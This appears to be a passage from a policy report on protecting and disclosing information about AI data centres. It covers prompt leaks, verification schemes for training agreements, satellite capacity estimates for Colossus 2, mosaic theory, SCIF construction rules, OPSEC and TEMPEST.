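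Other prompts were exposed without a break-in. An experiment that planted bait in prompts found that resellers in an online marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some prompts sent to American providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and one planted web address turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat. The experiment could not detect anyone who read a prompt without using the bait, so it may have missed other leaks. It also focused on outside providers and resellers, and does not show that the largest AI developers handle prompts the same way.

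Hackers have also stolen real conversations. They breached Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, and took chat transcripts from about 1 percent of the users of Notion, a note-taking service. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the attackers entered through Fireworks AI's own cloud provider. Fireworks AI thought they wanted money, possibly from reselling access to AI models. A thief with other aims could have searched the transcripts for a particular company's plans.

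### Security logs

Security logs record logins, opened files, badge swipes and alarms. A company's security staff read them, and some companies also send them to outside monitoring firms. There is no well-documented theft of such logs from an AI company, so their value to a thief is mostly inferred.

Google's security staff noticed one batch of Linwei Ding's uploads but had missed the earlier ones, so an insider who could read the alerts might have learned which kinds of upload attracted attention. Badge records could similarly show when a contractor usually arrives or when a building is nearly empty. However, they can mislead, as Ding's did, because they don't show who used the badge.

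DeepSeek's database is the closest real example, because logs kept for routine maintenance contained keys and descriptions of internal systems that an intruder would want. Wiz also found that anyone could take full control of the database, so an intruder might have been able to delete or alter entries and make an attack harder to trace. An organisation can change keys and alarm rules quickly, but staff habits and the names of important systems may stay the same for longer.

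### What inspectors want to see

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to check that companies complied. Inspectors would want to know which chips were training models, for how long and on what scale. A company would prefer to keep those facts from its competitors, and it may not trust the inspectors to protect them.

One proposed check would give inspectors a company's most valuable secret, its model's weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal for "training transcripts", which include copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

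Other checks need only physical measurements, so the inspector never sees prompts or weights. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that one GPU drew while it was idle or answering requests. A program learned the patterns of this permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training.

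The method depends on an honest first recording, because an operator who secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording can blind the monitor. The recording would also be worth stealing, because it describes the company's normal work on a particular chip. A thief who also obtained later readings could use it to interpret them.

Cryptographic commitments would let a company prove later what its records contained without handing them over at once. The company or a monitoring device puts each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to a long, unpredictable file. The device then digitally signs the string to show where it came from. If an inspector later asks for the record, the company produces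 it, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the record hasn't changed.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, describes a detailed version. The company first declares what its computers are doing. Devices called network taps copy the traffic and pass on the times, the headers (the part of a message that gives its address and other delivery details) and hashes of the contents. The company keeps the contents in case the inspector asks for them. The inspector then checks whether the traffic agrees with the declaration.

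The inspector can check the records by opening a small random sample. If 1 percent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of records. With 10 million records, 99.997 percent could stay sealed, and the company could require the inspector to read the 300 opened records in a secure room on its own site.

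The times and headers would still be exposed. Taps between the GPUs would collect much of the information that Jiang and colleagues used to work out how a company divides a training run. Taps at the edge of the data centre would miss this internal traffic, but could show how busy the service was at each hour, and the research note lists leaked usage patterns as a risk. It estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre, against about 0.2 to 1.5 percent for taps inside it. The edge taps would reveal less about training, but might miss hidden work that the internal taps would catch.

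Hashes can also fail to hide short or predictable records. If a power reading can take only 1,000 values, a thief can hash all 1,000 and see which result matches the stolen hash. The company can prevent this by attaching a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeping that number secret until an inspection.

A more awkward problem is that the company must keep the original records for as long as an inspector may ask for them. It might otherwise delete detailed chip readings after a few days, but an agreement could require it to store them for years. A thief who broke into that archive would get the records themselves and would not need the hashes.

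## How much of this information is public already?

An outsider can lawfully find out where a large AI data centre is, roughly how much power it can use and often which chips it contains. The secrets that would help an intruder most, such as power diagrams and guard routines, are much harder to find. A company that tries to hide everything about a site therefore spends effort hiding facts that anyone can see in a satellite image. It may also keep neighbours from learning about air pollution from the site.

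### Estimating the size of Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses public sources to estimate that by mid-June 2026 the site could supply 946 megawatts to its computers, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI also identified the likely chips, Nvidia's B200 and B300, and three companies that use them: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor.

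Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers make such estimates. They usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. Large AI data centres are fairly easy to recognise by their cooling units, which have big fans and sit on or around the buildings, their rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Free images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. In commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, the researchers can count the fans on a cooling unit.

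They count fans because a site cannot run more computers than it can cool. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

power for computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, corresponds to a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

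A data centre normally needs an air permit because its backup generators pollute the air, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Utilities publish information too. According to a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility, cited by Cleanview, xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid at its first Colossus site and had asked for 150 more.

For Colossus 2, the best source was SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing. Epoch AI quotes it as describing two clusters of 210 and 220 megawatts and an expansion of more than 400 megawatts, for a total of at least 830. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts. Satellite images, used as a check, showed enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generating equipment for about 900, so the company had evidently carried out the expansion.

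Such checks can also expose exaggeration. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, an Epoch AI image suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, the range is about 680 to 1,320. The error for Colossus 2 is probably smaller, because the company disclosed so much. By late November 2026 Epoch AI had raised its figure to 1,246 megawatts, which may reflect new construction rather than a correction. These figures are all for capacity. Actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and an outsider would need something like a stolen power log to follow it from day to day.

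Epoch AI is less sure about a site's chips than about its power, since it often has to infer the chips from what the owner was buying at the time. Its *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November 2026 that cut the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu by 45 percent, but the power estimate by only 1 percent, because the researchers had changed their minds about which chips were inside. Epoch AI has also made a large error in estimating power. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

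### What the public sources leave out

The table compares what outsiders can learn about Colossus 2 with what an operator can normally keep private. The last column is partly inference, because nobody can list every document that is public.

| Type of information | What outsiders can learn | What usually stays private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facility drawings | Outlines of buildings; number and position of cooling units | Rooms, cable routes, which units back each other up |
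| Network configuration | Very little | Control networks, device settings, software versions |
| Security plans | Fences and gates | Guard routines, alarms, camera coverage |
| Suppliers and contracts | The chip maker and a few large deals | Most prices, delivery dates and maintenance firms |
| Capacity schedules | Past growth and a projection of 1,531 megawatts in early 2027 | Exact handover dates and the purpose of each cluster |
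| Telemetry and usage logs | Some equipment seen running from the air | Actual load, faults, each customer's share of the chips |

Some documents fall between the two columns. Epoch AI notes that permit applications often contain blueprints. Those in an air permit application may show little more than where the generators stand, but those in a building permit application could show the interior. A job advertisement for a technician may name the brand of control system the site uses, so a hacker would know which manuals to read. An operator that wants to protect these details has to check what its lawyers, builders and recruiters send out.

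Companies seem to think about such disclosures mainly in commercial terms. SpaceX told investors how much computing power it had, and boasted in its *S-1/A* that it had brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days. It was more careful about cost, and removed a figure from an earlier draft before filing. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, that draft said the first two clusters cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The research firm PitchBook had seen the draft.

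The deleted number would have been worth a lot to a competitor, but it would be of no obvious use to a saboteur. Epoch AI assumes construction costs of $12 million per megawatt, or about $11.4 billion for 946 megawatts. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the same capacity would cost about $2.6 billion. The two figures may not include the same items, but satellite images could not have revealed the difference.

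### When harmless facts combine

Epoch AI's work shows that scattered facts can be more useful when combined. A stock-market filing gives a planned capacity and an image gives a date, but only someone with both knows that the plan went ahead. American lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory, and it is the same concern as NCSC's aggregation risk. US officials can classify a compilation of facts that are individually unclassified.

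The theory comes up most often when a government agency refuses a request under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that records that look harmless could fill gaps in what an adversary knows. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, found that agencies used this argument more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He accepted the theory as essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways that were impossible to disprove and easy to abuse, and he wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also considered the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but observed that people usually present it as an argument.

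The argument that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination is hard to disprove. Twenty facts can form more than a million combinations of two or more, so an official who wants to withhold one of them can almost always imagine a dangerous combination that includes it. The person who asked for the record cannot check, because the official may refuse to describe the combination by saying that the description would help an adversary.

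The claim becomes testable if whoever makes it has to say how the information could help an attacker, not just that it might. For example, an operator might ask a county to withhold the name of the firm that maintains a site's alarms, because an impostor could combine it with the firm's published holiday schedule. A judge or an independent reviewer could then ask whether the schedule is really public, whether the firm's vans already carry its name, and whether the site would let an impostor in anyway.

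By this standard, the case for hiding the capacity of Colossus 2 is weak, because the information needed to estimate it is already public and mostly reveals how large the site is. Its power diagram is much more worth hiding, since it would show attackers which equipment to target inside a building they already know about.

### The leaked list of Amazon's data centres

Amazon used to keep even the addresses of its data centres secret. It often rented space in other companies' buildings, with little outside to show it was there. On 11 October 2018, WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from late 2015 (*Amazon Atlas*, 2018) that gave the addresses and some operating details of more than 100 data centres in nine countries. Data Center Knowledge counted 38 buildings in Northern Virginia on the list, but cautioned that the list's accuracy was unclear.

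The document was also a partial supplier list. According to Data Center Dynamics, it named the companies that owned or ran many of the buildings, including Equinix and CyrusOne. TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see* adds that it had contact names, phone numbers and email addresses for many sites, along with special notes about each one. These details would have been easier to use for impersonation than for a bombing.

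No public account connects the WikiLeaks list to an attack. The closest candidate is a plot that the FBI stopped in 2021, in which Seth Pendley admitted planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers* describes how he sent an informant a list of data-centre addresses and later showed him a hand-drawn map with routes in and out. The department does not say where he found the addresses. They could have come from WikiLeaks, an online map or the trade press.

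Pendley failed because a member of the public reported him and his supplier of explosives was an undercover FBI employee. He had the building's address but little idea of how much depended on it, since he hoped the attack would destroy about 70 percent of the internet. The Iranian drone strikes of 2026 are not evidence against the list either, because they hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two countries it did not include.

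Eight years without a known attack is fairly weak evidence that the leak doesn't lead to attacks. If it caused one attack every eight years on average, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of seeing none by now. Thieves or impostors might also have used the phone numbers without anyone learning that they got them from WikiLeaks. Still, the episode makes it unlikely that publishing addresses leads to frequent attacks. Hiding the address of a new AI site would be difficult in any case, because its cooling equipment is visible from above. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to study because they have no obvious fans outside.

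### Should a site stay safe if its design leaks?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Its users should need to protect only the key, which they could easily change. Designers of security software still follow this principle, and people who distrust secrecy apply it to buildings too. A data centre whose safety depends on nobody having seen its drawings is not very safe, because thousands of people have worked on it and many of them have held copies.

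Manufacturers already publish much of the design of an AI data centre, because customers need this information to choose products. Epoch AI, for example, was able to base its calculations on Nvidia's reference design for a server rack and on public specifications for chillers. A thief who steals a particular site's drawings mainly learns how fairly familiar equipment is arranged there.

But an attacker needs the arrangement, and an operator cannot change it the way it can change a key. The number of attempts also matters. An attacker can run a copy of a program at home and try millions of inputs until one breaks it, so hiding the design only delays the discovery. A saboteur may get only one or two attempts at a building. In the earlier example of 40 similar units, an accurate drawing helped most when attempts were that limited.

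Publishing a building's design also helps its defenders less than publishing a program's source code helps the program's defenders. Thousands of organisations may use the same program, so many people have a reason to look for flaws, and one correction protects them all. Few people would study the drawings of somebody else's data centre without being paid. If 100 strangers each had a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting a particular flaw, there would be about an 87 percent chance that at least one of them did. If the operator instead hired ten engineers with a 20 percent chance each, the figure would be about 89 percent, and the operator would not have to show the drawings to anyone else.

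These figures depend on the engineers working independently and the operator listening to them. Engineers from one firm may overlook the same thing, and an operator can ignore a confidential report more easily than a newspaper article. Review by outsiders who have no stake in the project and are bound to confidentiality would solve part of this problem.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy has the design, but they don't have to publish it. An operator can follow this advice by putting backup units in separate rooms and testing what happens when one fails, while still keeping the drawings private. The disagreement is mainly about money, because a second cable route costs far more than a confidentiality agreement, and a company that trusts the agreement may decide it does not need the route. Secrecy is worth having as an extra layer of protection for drawings,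 but it is a poor substitute for redundancy because so many people hold copies.

### What the neighbours need to know

Secrecy also has drawbacks for people who live near a site. SpaceXAI powers Colossus 2 largely with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It installed temporary turbines there without air permits, and residents learned only in stages how many there were.

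| Date in 2026 | Temporary turbines | How the number became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 27 | xAI acknowledged them |
| May | 33, then 46 | The NAACP, a civil rights group, learned of 33; the state regulator then confirmed 46 to a news outlet |
| Mid-July | 59, of which 57 in Southaven | Reuters obtained emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants |
| End of July | 69 | SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator to remove them all |

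The figures for May come from Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* and the last from Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. The table shows how much public knowledge depended on lawsuits, journalists and records requests. It does not measure how much the company concealed, because some of the increase was new equipment.

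The emails in Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* also contained the manufacturers' emissions data for 32 of the turbines. Reuters used this data to calculate that 30 turbines in Southaven could release nearly 2,500 short tons of nitrogen oxides a year if they ran continuously at 80 percent of capacity. The federal threshold for a permit is 100 short tons. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs, and estimated asthma rates were already above the county average in 27 of the 28 census districts within five miles.

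xAI and the state regulator argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and temporary. The US Environmental Protection Agency had said in January that even temporary turbines need permits if they exceed the emissions thresholds. The NAACP sued in April to stop them. Residents could hardly take part in this dispute without knowing how many turbines there were and what they emitted.

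An attacker would have gained almost nothing from the same facts. Epoch AI had tracked the turbines' installation in satellite images, and thermal drone footage from the news organisation Floodlight, reproduced by Earthjustice, showed that some were running. Withholding the number of turbines would mainly have kept it from people who don't buy satellite images. The emissions data identify the turbines' models, which might be slightly useful to a saboteur, but the residents' need for the data is much more certain.

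The US Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit in June, arguing that restricting the turbines could threaten national security because xAI's systems support military operations. The department wanted to keep the turbines running, but an operator could use the same reasoning to ask a regulator to withhold its records from the public. The regulator would then need a way to test the claim.

Water use is a harder case because it can reveal something about the computers. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so a site that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would use about 42 litres a second, or 3.6 million litres a day. A competitor who saw the monthly water bill could roughly estimate the site's average load. The estimate would not be exact because the site drains some of the water to remove minerals. At a site with air-cooled equipment,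 such as Colossus 2, the bill would reveal much less.

A town needs to know whether its wells can supply a data centre, and monthly or yearly totals of water use are enough for that. Minute-by-minute readings are unnecessary and would reveal far more about the site's operations to outsiders. Similarly, residents and other customers of the utility have good reason to ask about peak electricity demand and who will pay for new power lines, but they don't need to see the site's wiring diagram.

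The public has a strong claim to know totals, such as emissions, water, noise, peak demand and the amount of fuel on the site. Details of arrangement and timing, such as which pump backs up which, where the cameras point and when the guards change, mostly help an intruder. Firefighters do need to know where the fuel and batteries are, but an operator can give them a plan without putting it online.

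Permit files contain both kinds of information, often in one document. A regulator could remove the interior drawings before publishing an application and have someone independent of the company check that it removed nothing else. Confidentiality agreements between developers and local governments could work similarly if they listed the protected documents instead of covering the whole project. Secrecy could also expire for some items. A delivery schedule may deserve protection until the equipment arrives, but the town has little reason to keep it secret afterwards.

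## How do classified facilities protect the same kinds of information?

The US government publishes the building standard for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where officials and contractors handle the most closely held intelligence. The standard covers details as small as the layers of wallboard, but the government restricts who sees the drawings of any particular SCIF. Other rules govern which companies may do classified work, and help agencies hide routine activity that could reveal a secret. Officials wrote nearly all of these rules for government information, so they bind a private data centre only if it takes on government work.

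### Building a SCIF

The basic rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Nobody may store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information in a room until an accrediting official has approved the room. The head of an intelligence agency can delegate the power to accredit rooms and the power to grant exceptions, but not to the same person. An accrediting official under pressure to open a building on time therefore cannot grant it an exception alone.

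Most of the practical detail is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). Each project has a site security manager, who assesses threats to the site with the accrediting official and writes a construction security plan. The accrediting official must approve this plan before anyone awards a building contract. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a set of slides, places a risk assessment, a start on the security plan, two checklists and approval of the concept before the invitation to bidders.

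This order is useful because bidders need drawings to price the work. Losing bidders on a SCIF may still learn something about its security, as they do with commercial meet-me rooms, but the rules for handling the documents are in place before any firm receives them.

The construction security plan also governs the drawings, which are often not classified. The engineers' slides describe project files as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified material that law or policy still requires agencies to protect. An architect must keep these files on a secure server and control how staff send them. Subcontractors have the same duties, and the slides list the cost to small businesses as a problem.

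The people who build a SCIF may lack security clearances. Under the specifications, American companies should do the work with US citizens, though they may also use permanent residents. Foreign workers require extra precautions, which the manager records in the plan. The accrediting official can require surveillance technicians, who screen the workers and watch those without clearances. Other possible measures include identity checks, random searches at the exits and a ban on cameras. SCIFs abroad are subject to further rules on buying, transporting and storing building materials, since someone could hide a listening device in them.

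These precautions limit how many outsiders can study or copy a whole design, but they cannot stop an electrician from remembering a room. Preferring citizens also does little to protect against a disloyal citizen.

The room's protection depends only partly on hiding its design. A typical wall has three layers of wallboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, and some rooms also need steel mesh or plywood. These specifications are public, but a 2015 revision changed the rules to reflect restrictions on who may receive the plans for installing a room's alarms. According to Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 draft borrows from these standards, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff leave secret material out, or within 15 if they lock it in approved containers. The walls therefore have to delay an intruder for minutes, even one who knows how they are built.

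Inside a SCIF, compartmented areas further limit what each person learns. In one type, staff may view restricted material on a screen but may not discuss or store it. Another type allows discussion, and a third allows storage. Everyone who can enter the storage area freely must have permission for every programme kept there. A manager could apply the same idea to drawings by letting an engineer view a wiring diagram on a screen but not take a copy away.

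### Choosing suppliers and limiting what they know

Companies that handle classified information come under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule on industrial security. A company first needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it is eligible to receive such information. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a particular need. Its key managers and the employees who will handle classified information also need personal clearances. A cleared company must check that a subcontractor is also cleared before passing classified information on.

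Officials then look for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company completes a form about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts, income and agreements. A company with a foreign owner can still qualify, but the owner may have to give up some control. Under a proxy agreement, for example, the owner hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens but keeps its financial interest.

The foreign-ownership form takes a lot of work. At a March 2026 meeting recorded in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), industry representative Jane Dinkel said a question on agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies spent months coordinating answers about irrelevant commercial arrangements. Companies also have only 30 days to report significant changes in foreign influence. The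 government has to protect the completed forms too, because each is a useful record of a supplier's owners and partners.

Personal clearances exclude few people. The director of the office that hears clearance appeals told the same meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The checks may still be effective, because people who expect to fail may never apply. But a check assesses a person at one moment, and Linwei Ding started looking for a job in China only after he had joined Google. The US Department of Energy now monitors cleared people continuously and opens a reinvestigation only when something questionable appears.

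Oversight is looser for unclassified material, which includes many SCIF drawings. The Pentagon had planned to require contractors that handle CUI to pass an outside security assessment by 10 November 2026. It suspended that requirement in July and ordered a 60-day review, according to *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues, 2026). Contractors must still protect the information and can face legal claims if they do not. But for now, an agency may have to take an architect's word that its server is secure.

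Agencies can also limit what they tell suppliers. SR-7, a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, applies operations security to the supply chain. It covers the identities of users and suppliers and a system's purpose, configuration, design specifications and test results. An organisation may withhold such facts from a supplier, or buy through an intermediary so that the manufacturer doesn't know who will use the product. NIST does not include SR-7 in any of its standard sets of controls, so an organisation has to decide to add it.

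SR-7 works best for standard goods. A generator manufacturer needs to know the voltage and the load, but not whose computers the generator will support. If an intermediary places the order, a saboteur at the factory has to choose which generators to tamper with at random, as in the earlier power-supply example. But a worker at the intermediary could still identify the buyer's orders, so the buyer depends on the intermediary to keep the secret. The method also fails for custom equipment, because a firm that designs a cooling system needs details of the building and usually sends engineers to maintain the system.

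### Operations security

Operations security (OPSEC) is the practice of finding and hiding unclassified details from which an adversary could infer secrets. It began during the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing raids were doing less damage than commanders had expected. *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified National Security Agency history, explains that US personnel thought North Vietnam was unlikely to be breaking their best codes and could not have enough spies to learn of every operation. They concluded that American forces must be giving the raids away themselves.

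A team code-named PURPLE DRAGON studied the raids from the enemy's point of view. According to flyingpenguin's blog article *Hacker History of OPSEC*, the team found that refuelling aircraft took off hours ahead of the bombers and circled in predictable places. The raids followed fixed schedules, and radio warnings meant to keep friendly aircraft away from a target also revealed its location to anyone listening. The North Vietnamese monitored radio traffic closely. According to the history blog Station HYPO, American soldiers captured 12 members of a North Vietnamese radio-interception unit in 1969, along with some 2,000 documents.

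The National Security Agency's history calls PURPLE DRAGON a major success, though the agency had played a large part in the programme. The US military made similar programmes compulsory for all its commands before the war ended, and President Reagan later extended them to civilian agencies with national security work.

The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990) divides operations security (OPSEC) into five steps: identifying critical information, analysing threats, analysing vulnerabilities, assessing risks and applying countermeasures. To see how the steps fit together, suppose an AI company is preparing a three-month training run at a 100-megawatt site.

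The company first decides which information is critical. It includes the start date, because a competitor could use it to work out when to expect a new model and launch its own product earlier. The site's size doesn't count as critical, since anyone can estimate it from satellite images.

The second step is to consider who wants the date and how they could get it. The competitor can question suppliers, hire former employees and buy data about the electricity grid, but is unlikely to break into the building. An intelligence agency could also read a supplier's email, so the threat from it would need a separate analysis.

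For the third step, staff at this site follow the preparations in order, look for anything the competitor could notice, and find four such signs. The OPSEC Support Staff call these signs indicators, and observe that the easiest to collect usually come from support work such as logistics, budgeting and maintenance.

They then estimate the risk from each indicator by multiplying the chance that the competitor collects and understands it by the harm, which they put at $10 million. Finally, they compare that risk with the cost of a countermeasure. For simplicity, they assume in the table that each countermeasure works perfectly.

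| Indicator | Chance it reveals the date | Expected loss from this indicator alone | Countermeasure | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling engineers are on call from that Monday | 10% | $1 million | Keep them on call all quarter | $300,000 |
| The electricity supplier receives notice of the extra load | 5% | $500,000 | Give a range of dates to a few named staff | $50,000 |
| Visiting network engineers fill a hotel | 2% | $200,000 | Stagger their visits | $10,000 |
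| The site's power use jumps | 20% | $2 million | Run the chips at full power for the previous month | $4.3 million |

The fourth countermeasure would use 72,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $4.3 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. That is more than twice the expected loss, so the company should not pay for it. According to the OPSEC Support Staff, protection is sometimes unaffordable, and the manager must then accept the risk or cancel the operation.

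The first three countermeasures are worthwhile. If the indicators are independent, together they have about a 33 percent chance of revealing the date. Removing the first three indicators leaves the 20 percent chance from the power readings. This reduction of 13 percentage points is worth $1.3 million and costs $360,000. The three expected losses add up to $1.7 million, but the reduction is worth less than that because the competitor gains nothing from learning the same date twice.

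But the answer depends on guesses. If the cooling engineers had only a 2 percent chance of revealing the date, keeping them on call all quarter would cost more than it saved. Countermeasures can also create new indicators, so the company has to keep repeating the analysis. For example, a hotel might notice that a regular customer has suddenly started spreading its bookings over many dates.

### TEMPEST

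TEMPEST is the set of US standards against eavesdropping on a computer's side channels, such as the radio waves it gives off and the signals that travel along its power cables. A specialist reviews the plans for a SCIF and recommends protection, preferably before construction. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) lists measures such as metal enclosures, shielded cables, fibre optics and power-line filters.

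Distance can partly replace shielding, so a site with a lot of land around it may need less metal than an office in a city. Under the technical specifications, a SCIF needs radio shielding if its signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area its owner can inspect. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so an eavesdropper ten times as far away receives a hundredth as much. A 60-decibel shield lets through a millionth of the power, which weakens a signal as much as moving the eavesdropper 1,000 times as far away.

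Shielding only weakens signals, and a badly sealed door or duct can let more of them out. Isaac Fisher, a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, therefore goes too far when he claims in the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) that a properly built SCIF is immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. TEMPEST also cannot hide a building's electricity use. A filter can block the fast signals that carry data along a cable, but it has to let the power through, so the slower cycle that Kimpson and colleagues used to detect training could still appear in the site's power readings. Hiding that cycle would require something like a large battery to smooth the load.

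### Classifying a combination of facts

Under Executive Order 13526, which governs US classification, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if the facts together reveal an association or relationship that none of them reveals individually. That association or relationship must itself qualify for classification.

Suppose a government laboratory rents a hall in a data centre. A staff list names a weapons scientist, a parking record shows visits to the data centre, and an invoice shows the rental. If the three records together reveal that the hall is for weapons research, officials could classify the combined file while leaving each record unclassified. They could not classify it merely because it was long. This test is stricter than some versions of the mosaic argument.

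SCIF planners follow a similar rule. Under the technical specifications, information that links a threat level to a SCIF's location is normally classified as highly as the document that gave the threat level, even though the location alone may not be secret. This differs slightly from classification by compilation because the threat document is already classified.

The rule is difficult to apply to large archives. A collection of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs, too many to review. Agencies can write guides that name sensitive combinations in advance, but an employee might still create an unexpected one by putting several records in the same folder. A private company cannot use the rule for its own secrets, because the order covers only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls.

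### Two protected categories for private facilities

Some federal rules protect information about private plants without classifying it. Two of these systems cover the information closest to a data centre's secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs Safeguards Information, which covers the security of nuclear facilities and materials. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is mainly responsible for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), formerly called Critical Energy Infrastructure Information.

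| | Safeguards Information | CEII |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical contents | Security plans, alarm layouts, guard procedures, lists of vital equipment | Detailed engineering or vulnerability information about energy systems that could help someone plan an attack |
| Who may see it | People who need it for their work and pass a background check, normally including an FBI criminal-history check | The system's owner, and people who show FERC a need and sign a confidentiality agreement |
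| Penalties | Civil fines for anyone who breaks the rules; criminal prosecution for wilful violations | Sanctions for federal staff who knowingly and wilfully disclose it; others are bound mainly by their agreements |

Both categories exclude some facts that the public already has. Many drawings count as Safeguards Information only if they show security features that people cannot easily see. CEII excludes information that only gives a facility's general location. These limits resemble the distinction between a data centre's visible size and its internal layout.

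Nuclear rules protect Safeguards Information more strongly than a contract would, because they bind anyone who obtains it, including a subcontractor who never signed an agreement. A company that relies on contracts may be unable to sue a stranger who finds its drawings, unless trade-secret law applies. The nuclear rules also require holders to lock unattended documents in a security container.

Neither category covers an ordinary AI data centre's own power diagram. A utility's detailed plans for the grid around the site might qualify as CEII if FERC received them, but the wiring on the data centre's side of the meter normally would not. An AI company can write the same handling rules into its contracts, but it cannot impose the criminal penalties.

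### Costs and failures

A SCIF costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot on average, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. A 10,000-square-foot facility would therefore cost $3.5 million to $10 million. Accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months, an industry representative told the March 2026 meeting. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together, so the two estimates are probably counted differently.

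Changes in the rules make the cost harder to predict. ICD 705 let agencies keep older SCIFs under the standards that applied when they were last accredited. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to Fisher. Stolley and colleagues expected new shielding requirements to force many owners to rebuild completely. But in May 2026 officials withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield says the existing specifications still apply and a revision is coming. It advises contractors not to wait, though as a property firm it benefits if they follow that advice.

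Congress did not know the total cost of bringing every sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) into compliance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed requiring the Director of National Intelligence to estimate it, and the requirement became section 6308 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-60* (2025).

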